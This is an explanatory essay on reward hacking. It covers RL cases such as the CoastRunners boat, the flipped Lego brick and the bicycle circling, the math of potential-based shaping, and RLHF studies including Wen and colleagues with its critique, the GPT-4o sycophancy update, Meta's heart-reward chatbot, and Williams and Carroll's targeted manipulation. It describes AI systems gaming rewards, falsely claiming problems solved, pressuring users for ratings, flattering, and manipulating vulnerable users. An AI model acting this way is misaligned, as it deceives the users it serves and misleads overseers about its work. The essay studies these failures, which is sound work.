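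*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which tests language agents on NetHack, reports a progress score alongside the game's score. The progress score uses records of human games to estimate how likely a player who has reached a given stage is to ascend eventually, from 0 per cent at the start to 100 per cent for ascension. The environment still rewards agents for the change in the game's score, so the progress score only improves how researchers judge them. Training on the progress score could create a new loophole, because the human players behind the estimates had mostly survived by playing well. An agent that just ran down the stairs might get credit for a strong position shortly before it died.

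### The block that had to be high

The boat and the StarCraft agents earned too much reward for intermediate steps. A reward can also describe the finished result badly. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Their default reward was 1 for success and 0 for anything else, which gave the arm little to learn from. With the original version of their learning algorithm, the arm made no apparent progress on stacking after a million steps, even though it started each attempt already holding the brick.

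Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red brick on a blue one. It earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the brick. The arm turned the red brick upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the bricks.

If the bricks are the same size, stacking the red brick on the blue one earns the same reward as turning it upside down on the table, because both leave the red brick's bottom face one brick's height above the table. Flipping the brick is much easier than grasping it, lifting it and lining it up.

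Krakovna and colleagues say that a fuller specification would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both requirements are obvious once mentioned, but people who ask for one brick on top of another don't normally add that it should be the right way up.

### The bicycle and reward shaping

Reward shaping adds rewards for progress to the reward for the final result, and it can go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm gave an early example in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, which was 1,000 metres away according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal.

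An agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes the designers' explanation that they "did not punish it for driving away from" the goal.

Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses none for moving away. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points, but only once. Riding in a circle that goes 10 metres nearer and then 10 metres back earns 10 points per lap, so after 101 laps the agent has earned 1,010 points and can keep earning more.

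Adding a reward for reaching the goal does not necessarily solve this. In a simplified version that Klassen uses, every move subtracts 1 point, a move in the right direction also adds 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 1 point in total (3 − 1 − 1), and an agent with enough time can repeat this until it has earned more than 100.

The obvious repair is to charge the bicycle for riding away. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a general form of this repair and proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives an extra reward:

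F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it arrives one step later. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full.

The formula makes the extra rewards cancel along the way. Over T steps, starting in state s₀, their discounted total is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first move adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, and the terms for every later state except the last cancel in the same way. The total therefore depends on where the agent starts, where it ends and how many steps it takes, but not on which states it visits in between.

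For the bicycle, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal in metres. With γ = 1, F is the number of metres the bicycle has moved closer to the goal, and it is negative when the bicycle moves away. A lap of the circle now earns +10 while the bicycle approaches the goal and −10 while it moves away, for a total of 0. Riding straight to the goal still earns 1,000, one point per metre, so the agent gets feedback long before it arrives.

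With γ below 1, one lap does earn something, because the bicycle returns to the same potential but the later potential is discounted. This still gives the agent no reason to circle. If it circles forever, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero, and the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The total is the same if it rides to the goal, where the potential is zero, so the choice between circling and riding to the goal depends only on the original reward.

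The proof, which Klassen's lecture sets out, compares the value of different actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts in the best possible way afterwards. It equals the expected reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s', a')]

Here E means the average over the states that might come next, R is the original reward, and the maximum is over the next actions a'. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s') on the right:

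Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

This is the same equation as before, with R + F in place of R and Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Under the shaped reward, the value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still best. Values under any other policy also fall by Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original one.

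When γ = 1, the task must also eventually end whatever the agent does, with no reward after that. The end state's potential is set to zero so that the formulas above hold exactly.

### What the repair leaves unrepaired

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward. If that reward fails to capture the goal, the shaped reward fails in the same way. For example, if the original reward is the height of the brick's bottom face, flipping the brick earns as much as stacking it, and no choice of potential will make stacking the better policy.

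Whether potential-based shaping would fix CoastRunners depends on what counts as the original reward. If it is the game's score, circling the lagoon remains the best strategy. Krakovna and colleagues instead treat the points for targets as a shaping reward and finishing the race as the real task. In that case, the fix would work. The potential could count the targets that are currently down, so the boat would lose a point whenever one came back up, and a lap of the lagoon would earn nothing overall (with γ = 1). But the designers would also have to add a reward for finishing the race, which the game's score did not include.

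The result also assumes that each run continues until the task ends. If the software stops every run after a fixed time, the total extra reward depends on the state the agent has reached by then, and that can change which policy is best.

The result also does not guarantee that the agent will find the best policy, or find it quickly. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which would make learning easy. A designer who knew those values would hardly need to train the agent, so in practice they have to be approximated. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tried the method on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but was much less sensitive to the size of the extra rewards.

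Sometimes better algorithms make shaping unnecessary. About 20 years after the first bicycle experiments, other researchers trained a single agent to balance and steer to the target without shaping, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model*.

### Loopholes in the environment

An agent can also exploit a fault in the environment even when its reward function is reasonable, as happened in the same StarCraft benchmark. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without reward shaping, in which the rewards rose and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over the army.

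The reward rose because the army was doing better, so the reward measured battles correctly. But the researchers wanted agents that could control an army themselves, and these agents had learned only to hand control to the built-in AI. This meets the four conditions for reward hacking, even though nothing was wrong with rewarding victory. The researchers fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take control.

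The distinction is mainly useful for deciding what to fix. Dharna and colleagues say that a flawed reward generally needs to be replaced, while a flawed environment usually needs a bug fix or an explicit rule. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy. If the researchers had penalised agents for letting the built-in AI take over, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the same behaviour as an exploit of the reward.

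| Case | Intended goal | Reward | Exploit | Why it paid | Change made or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Finish the race quickly | Points for hitting targets | Circle in a lagoon | Three targets kept reappearing | Proposed: demonstrations, human ratings, learning from similar games |
| NetHack | Fetch the amulet and ascend | Change in the game's score | Stay on early levels killing monsters | Safer points, especially for weak characters | A separate measure of progress |
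| StarCraft II shields | Win battles | Damage, kills and a bonus for winning | Let enemy shields recharge, then attack again | Damage to a recharged shield counted again | Developers patched the exploit |
| Pokémon Red | Explore the game world | A reward for each new screen | Stay near animated water and flowers | Animation kept producing new screens | A higher threshold for novelty |
| Lego bricks | Stack red on blue | Height of the red brick's bottom face | Turn the red brick over | Same height for less work | Proposed: also check which way up it is and whether it lines up |
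| Bicycle | Ride to a distant goal | A reward for riding nearer, no penalty for riding away | Ride in circles | Each lap earned reward again | General repair: F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| StarCraft II boundary | Learn to control an army | Success in battle | Leave the control area | The built-in AI took over and fought well | New rules at the boundary |

### Are these just designers' mistakes?

Arguably, the agents did nothing wrong. Somebody chose a bad reward or left a loophole in the environment, and the agent did what its training favoured. Krakovna and colleagues largely agree. They attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", and add that an unexpected loophole is a good sign for researchers who only want to test an algorithm, because it shows that the algorithm is good at finding reward.

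The objection seems right about blame, since an agent can't be at fault for missing a goal that nobody gave it. But it is often meant to suggest that more careful designers would avoid the problem, which is much less convincing. Amodei and colleagues had already argued that the mistakes have common causes, and some mistakes are practically invisible until an agent finds them.

Dharna and colleagues give a second NetHack example of how this can happen. Martin Klissarov and colleagues wanted an agent to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. They trained a reward model on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress, and this reward model encouraged the agent to explore. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts, an unprecedented rate on a task where earlier methods had often failed.

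The researchers found that the agent stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. This made its character hallucinate, so every monster kept changing its appearance at random. Often one eventually looked like the Oracle. The environment checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this trick, so testing the reward with them would not have revealed it. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their agent found it because it explored more effectively and reached rarer parts of the game. Dharna and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

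### What the anecdotes can show

Another objection is that a list of striking stories doesn't show how often reward hacking happens. The strength of this objection depends on where the stories came from. Dharna and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes through their professional networks and social media, and approached some researchers directly. They were following up on an earlier collection about evolutionary algorithms. They explained in the call that such stories mostly circulate by word of mouth, so nobody knows how accurate they are. They asked anyone who had not done the experiment themselves to name someone who could give a firsthand account.

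The resulting paper contains 26 accounts, representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and most of the new material comes from the scientists involved. The other ten come from public sources such as interviews, papers and blog posts, and the team contacted some of the original researchers to clarify details. The paper marks direct quotations and lists the source of each account. The call also promised contributors a chance to read the paper before its final publication.

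This is a good way to stop people from exaggerating a story as they retell it, but it depends on what researchers remember and choose to tell, and it doesn't replace repeating the experiments. Not all 26 accounts are examples of reward hacking. Twelve are in the chapter on that subject, six about rewards and scores and six about environments. Others, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, are successes.

The objection is correct about frequency. The call was for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe, so people had no reason to submit training runs that went as planned. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by April 2020, but nobody can turn either collection into a rate without knowing how many training runs produced no exploit. Dharna and colleagues go further than their evidence allows when they write that mischief is "the rule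 and not the exception" for AI agents.

The collections are better evidence about how reward hacking works. One well-documented case shows that a kind of loophole exists, and a designer who has read about the lagoon example can check whether a new environment has rewards that reappear. The collections also show that similar exploits occur under different training methods. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures by selecting those whose centre of mass moved fastest horizontally. Instead of learning to walk, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Reinforcement learning later produced similar bodies in another simulator, so it is hard to blame the problem on one algorithm.

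## Human satisfaction and measured approval

Anyone watching the boat circle in the lagoon would have seen that it wasn't doing what it was meant to do. When a game score is a poor measure of success, an obvious remedy is therefore to have people judge the behaviour instead. This closes many loopholes, but training software can't use a person's opinion directly. It uses a rating, or a prediction of a rating, and a system can raise either one without benefiting the person.

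### Benefit, satisfaction, approval and predicted approval

Four things are easy to confuse when people judge an AI system:

1. Benefit is what is good for the person, or what they asked for.
2. Satisfaction is how content the person is with the result.
3. Approval is what the person expresses, through a rating, a click or a choice between two replies.
4. Predicted approval is a reward model's estimate of that approval.

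A user's benefit, satisfaction and rating usually rise together with the reward model's score. If a chatbot fixes a customer's broadband, the customer benefits, feels satisfied and probably clicks the thumbs-up, and a reward model would probably give the conversation a high score. Developers therefore use ratings and reward model scores, which are easy to measure, in place of benefit and satisfaction.

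But each can rise while the one before it falls. Suppose the chatbot promises an engineer for tomorrow without booking one. The customer is more satisfied than they would be with a real appointment next week, but worse off, because nobody will come. If the chatbot refuses to end the conversation without a rating and warns that a low one will delay the repair, approval rises as satisfaction falls. And if the reward model was trained on ratings from people who liked thorough replies, it may score a list of twenty troubleshooting steps highest, even though real customers vote it down.

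Whether earning high ratings from people is reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. If they built a program to tell jokes that people enjoy, and people do enjoy the jokes and rate them highly, the program has achieved its goal and is not reward hacking. Gaining approval by exploiting what raters fail to notice is reward hacking, because the approval was supposed to indicate something that is missing.

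A rough check is whether the rater would keep the rating after learning everything relevant about the answer. The customer waiting for the engineer would take back the thumbs-up, while someone who laughed at a joke would have no reason to. The check misses some cases, such as a customer who gives five stars under threat of a delay and already knows everything relevant.

### One hundred support conversations

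In a hypothetical example, a company trains a support chatbot on customers' approval, and training could produce either of two policies. Over 100 conversations, policy A solves 70 problems and admits that it could not solve the other 30. Policy B solves only 40 but tells all 100 customers that their problem is solved.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 70 | 40 |
| Customers told that their problem is solved | 70 | 100 |
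| Approvals from customers with solved problems | 56 | 32 |
| Approvals from customers with unsolved problems | 4 | 43 |
| Total approvals | 60 | 75 |

Training on approval selects policy B, just as training on visible toys selected using the sofa to hide them. If the chatbot goes from using each policy half the time to always using policy B, approvals per 100 conversations rise from 67.5 to 75, while solved problems fall from 55 to 40.

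Both policies win approval from 80 per cent of the customers they help. Policy B's advantage comes from its unsolved cases. Of these 60 cases, 43 end in approval (72 per cent), compared with 4 of policy A's 30 (13 per cent).

The false claims also remove most of the incentive to solve problems. When the chatbot is honest, solving a problem raises the chance of approval from 13 to 80 per cent. When it always claims success, solving the problem raises it only from 72 to 80 per cent. If real solutions take longer and customers dislike waiting, that advantage could disappear.

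Training on approval doesn't have to make the chatbot less competent, though. At the same rates, a policy that solved 70 problems and lied to the other 30 customers by claiming to have solved theirs too would earn about 77 approvals, more than either A or B.

Policy B meets all four conditions for reward hacking if the company wanted its customers' problems solved. If the company only wanted a good approval figure for its annual report, policy B did what the company wanted, and the customers should complain about the company's goal rather than a training failure.

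The company could ask for ratings a week later, when customers know whether their problem is solved. If policy B's customers with unsolved problems then approved at the same rate as policy A's, 4 in 30, policy B would get 40 approvals and policy A would still get 60, so training would select policy A.

### What raters cannot see

An experiment with human ratings produced a visual version of policy B. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early form of RLHF, developed with DeepMind, in which people compared short video clips of an agent instead of written replies. The method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand for the same task, and it produced a less elegant backflip.

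In another task, a robot was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had a grip. Dharna and colleagues explain that the human raters saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The researchers fixed the problem without a new learning algorithm by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters estimate depth.

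Visual cues such as white lines don't help people check a long argument or a complicated program. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people become easier to fool after a model trains on signals derived from human ratings. Their notation separates correctness, human judgements and the reward used in training, which correspond roughly to benefit, approval and predicted approval.

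In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading work, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Correct judgements earned more money. The researchers compared results on 250 problems per task before and after RLHF, without telling the evaluators which version of the model they were judging.

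| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on similar judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

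Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The figures for wrong answers cover only problems that both versions got wrong, so differences between the problems don't explain them. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. Those programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that a person would think of. One passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was completely confident in it, but it passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests.

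Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, this training did not improve the models' explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. A developer who compared models by approval could therefore have rejected the more accurate one.

### A challenge to the experiment

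In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report serious problems in the experiment's code. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage. The model in training usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so there was little to reward except persuasive argument.

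They first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models had learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. When they switched to a newer language model, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the shortened passages alone do not explain the original result.

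Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but in another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result. That version includes a reply from the original team, who argue that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power. The team says it deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check a long text.

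The reply is a reasonable defence of studying weak supervision, but it doesn't support the original paper's claim to have tested standard practice, because the paper never mentioned that the model itself usually lacked the information it needed. The reading results are still good evidence that training against a grader that cannot check the truth makes wrong answers more convincing to people, but they are poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does this. The criticism weakens the programming results less, although they come from only ten evaluators.

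### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Raters can also reward qualities they notice, such as agreement. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful. It is reward hacking when it earns a high score but the designers wanted honest help.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It started to withdraw the update on 28 April and restore the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

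The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI says that this feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable replies. The company believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the model. In A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions, people seemed to like it. OpenAI's automatic evaluations also looked good, but none that it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

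The case meets the conditions for reward hacking if OpenAI's explanation is right. The intended goal is unusually clear because OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy. The cause is less certain because OpenAI gave its explanation as an early assessment and had combined several changes without separating their effects. Its account therefore supports the claim that user ratings contributed to the problem, but not that they were the only cause.

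In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help when users discover their mistakes, since someone who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may rate the advice differently six months later. It helps less when users never find out that the advice was bad.

### When the reward model gets it wrong

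Developers who train against a reward model add the risk that it predicts approval badly. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of answers that tests whether a reward model scores the good answer in each pair higher than the flawed one.

Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers for 784 of the pairs, which covered law, policy and compliance. A language model then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw while keeping the length and structure the same, and three law students reviewed the results. The flaws included invented authority, missing steps in the reasoning and excessive agreement with the user. The flawed answers were only 1 per cent longer on average, so a preference for longer answers could not by itself explain a reward model's errors. The other 419 pairs came from an existing test of how well models judge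 whether an answer follows its instructions.

Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models with downloadable weights on 967 held-out pairs of answers. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was much lower on particular flaws. One model was right in 74 per cent of pairs overall, but in only 21 per cent of those where the flawed answer was a copy of the good one with appropriate caveats removed. Training against that reward model would probably teach a language model to drop its caveats, though the researchers didn't run such training. Larger models were not reliably better, as the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

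The benchmark compares reward models with experts, not with the raters whose approval the models are supposed to predict. Ordinary raters might also prefer a legal answer without caveats. If so, a reward model that scores it higher is predicting their approval correctly, and the problem is that their approval is a poor guide to quality. The results show that predicted approval can differ from expert judgement, but not whether the models mispredicted the raters or the raters disagreed with the experts.

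An experiment at Meta shows why accurate prediction isn't enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. The researchers then trained new versions of the chatbot partly on this score, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

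With the strongest weight on hearts, real users gave 28 per cent more of them, but the helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. The chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions and began to say goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly replied with a cheerful farewell. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Their share of all messages rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent.

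The goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts. If the extra goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, as before, they would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which many users may have liked. So the same training run may have taught the model both to please people and to game their reactions. The fall in helpfulness is also indirect evidence, because that score came from another reward model.

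### Users who are content because they were deceived

A user who has been lied to can still be satisfied, so satisfaction alone may not show that a system has succeeded. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested such a case in *RLHS* (2025), with 200 people in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and questioned a chatbot about three products before deciding whether to buy one. Participants rated the chatbot immediately, and buyers rated it again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

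The researchers compared two versions of a chatbot built on a small language model. In training, another language model played the customer and judged the chatbot's service. It judged one version straight after the conversation, and the other only after it was given a simulation of what happened after the purchase. With the simulation, exaggerating a product's features could no longer improve the judgement, because the simulated outcome depended on the product and not on the chatbot's description of it.

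| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so they did not show which chatbot was better. The measure of benefit was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. With the first chatbot, the average was below zero, so participants would have done better on average to buy nothing. The study used only ten scenarios, with requirements that the researchers assigned, so its numbers might not apply to people spending their own money.

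Hardly any shop, and no customer, would say the goal was only for customers to feel satisfied at the end of the conversation. If the designers did have only that goal, the first chatbot succeeded. But people want to be satisfied with a television because it is the one they asked for, and the chatbot satisfied the buyer with one that wasn't. If the goal was to meet the buyer's requirement, this is reward hacking even if the buyer never notices the lower resolution.

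### Recommenders that maximise watching

An app that recommends videos may train on how long people watch, and it may learn to show infuriating videos that people can't stop watching and later regret. Whether this is reward hacking depends on why the company chose watch time.

If the company sells advertisements and wants people to watch as much as possible, the recommender's score matches the company's goal, so its behaviour is not reward hacking, even if it is bad for viewers. If the company instead chose watch time to indicate what people enjoy, the same behaviour is reward hacking, because the recommender has exploited a mismatch between the score and the goal. Companies often claim to want both watch time and enjoyment, which makes such cases hard to classify from outside.

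*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, compares training on a reward model with training on users' actual behaviour. It argues that behaviour signals "directly reflect real user preferences" and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. In live tests, training on behaviour raised watch time by 0.61 per cent, compared with 0.54 per cent for the reward model. It also raised time spent in the app slightly more than the reward model did.

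Using real behaviour avoids errors in predicting it. But the tests measured success by watching and time in the app, so they can't show whether people were glad to have spent the extra time. The report's argument holds only if watching something means preferring it. There is reason to doubt this, because people sometimes stay up later on their phones than they want to.

### Making people easier to please

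A system could also raise satisfaction by changing the people it serves. For example, a support chatbot might tell every customer that repairs usually take three weeks, when most take one. A customer whose engineer arrives after ten days would then be delighted and give a sincere high rating because the false estimate had lowered their expectations, even though the repair was slower than usual.

Changing what pleases people isn't always wrong. A good music teacher makes pupils enjoy pieces that once bored them, and most pupils are grateful for it. Satisfaction scores alone can't distinguish this teacher from a chatbot that changes its users' tastes to score well, since both raise satisfaction. The two differ in how they change people and in whether people would accept the change if they understood it. Designers therefore need to decide which ways of satisfying users count and include that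 in the reward. Otherwise, changing the users may be an easier way for a system to score well than improving the service.

A system can also learn to target the people who are easiest to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to earn positive feedback through manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others appropriately.

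That makes the problem hard to find by sampling. If 2 per cent of users receive manipulative replies, a developer who reads the conversations of 50 random users has about a 36 per cent chance of finding none. The users in this study were simulated, so the results show what the training method can produce rather than how often real people receive such replies.

### When satisfaction is only a proxy

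Satisfaction may be most of what people want from a joke, a song or a bedtime story, but when they ask for tax advice, medical information or computer code, it is useful mainly as a sign that the work was done properly. A patient can be satisfied with a reassuring but wrong diagnosis and still be ill. Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would be a proxy in these cases, and a system could exploit it by reassuring people whether or not its work was correct.

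Many requests fall between the two. Someone who shares a poem with a chatbot may want encouragement, criticism or both, so a compliment that helps one person could be useless to another. Designers can't settle this by measuring satisfaction more precisely, because they first have to know what the person wanted the feedback for.

People sometimes have hardly any stable opinion to measure. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people to compare texts, then secretly swapped their choices, and they failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. Some may not have been paying attention, but a developer who trains on their answers has the same problem either way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

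Random mistakes of this kind mostly average out over many ratings, and they aren't reward hacking. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions. A consistent bias is more dangerous in training, because a system can earn more approval by producing whatever the bias favours.

### A multiple-choice question

A typical quiz question on this subject looks like this:

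Which of the following best describes reward hacking?

- A. An AI system optimises for human satisfaction.
- B. An AI system gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward was set up, without achieving the intended goal.
- C. An AI system learns slowly because it rarely receives any reward.
- D. An attacker breaks into an AI system and copies it.

Reward hacking involves a mismatch between the score and the goal, so a system can satisfy people without hacking its reward. A joke-telling program that people really enjoy, for example, is doing what it was designed to do. Many real cases of reward hacking also involve no human to satisfy, such as the boat in a racing game that circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race.

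Human satisfaction is easy to confuse with measured approval because many of the best-known chatbot failures involve pleasing people. OpenAI, for instance, trained an update to GPT-4o on what users liked, and the model began to flatter them. Researchers add to the confusion by also using the word "satisfaction" for ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), for example, measures "user satisfaction" as the share of replies that receive the top rating from an evaluator. After RLHF, that share rose to more than 80 per cent, while misleading language, including unverified claims and evasive wording, became more common in a shopping test.

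Someone who reads option A that way has noticed a real danger, but the option doesn't describe anything going wrong. It would be correct if it described an AI system that earns high satisfaction ratings by convincing people it has solved problems it hasn't.

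## Two mathematical definitions

The four informal conditions for reward hacking require judging what the designers wanted and whether they got it. That works for classifying individual cases, but proving when a proxy is safe to optimise requires a definition that depends only on rewards and policies. Two groups have proposed quite different definitions of this kind.

### Why a formal definition is hard

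*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out two problems with the obvious definition of reward hacking, that it occurs when optimising a proxy leads to low true reward.

Suppose a system trains on the true reward with its sign reversed, so every good action loses points. Training would minimize the true reward, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this isn't reward hacking, because the reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy. A definition therefore has to exclude rewards that nobody had reason to use.

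The word "low" also needs a threshold, because almost any proxy produces less true reward than the best possible policy would earn. A chatbot that gives mediocre answers has not necessarily hacked its reward. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) said of reward hacking that "you kind of know it when you see it", and suggested that the lack of a formal definition had held back work on prevention.

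### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Skalse and colleagues avoid both problems by defining a property of reward functions instead of a property of behaviour. They ask whether improving a policy according to the proxy could ever make it worse according to the true reward. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π, which is the total reward it can expect. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π', such that:

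J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π') and J_true(π) < J_true(π')

If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie under either reward doesn't count. Whether they are unhackable also depends heavily on which policies are available.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. A list of three numbers gives the rewards for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, in that order, and the robot's total reward is the sum for the rooms it cleans. If every room is really worth 1, the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. A designer might leave out the kitchen and use the proxy [1, 1, 0], or reward only the attic with [1, 0, 0].

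| Rooms cleaned | True value [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable. Policies that score 0 on it have a true value of at most 1, those that score 1 have a true value of 1 or 2, and those that score 2 have a true value of at least 2. Moving to a higher proxy score can therefore leave the true value unchanged but can't lower it.

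The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it scores cleaning only the attic (1) higher than cleaning the other two rooms (0), but the true values are 1 and 2.

A designer might instead reward cleaning every room equally, using the proxy [1, 1, 1]. This proxy is unhackable if the true values are [1, 1.5, 2]. It becomes hackable if the kitchen's true value rises to 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 versus 1) but has a lower true value (2.5 versus 3).

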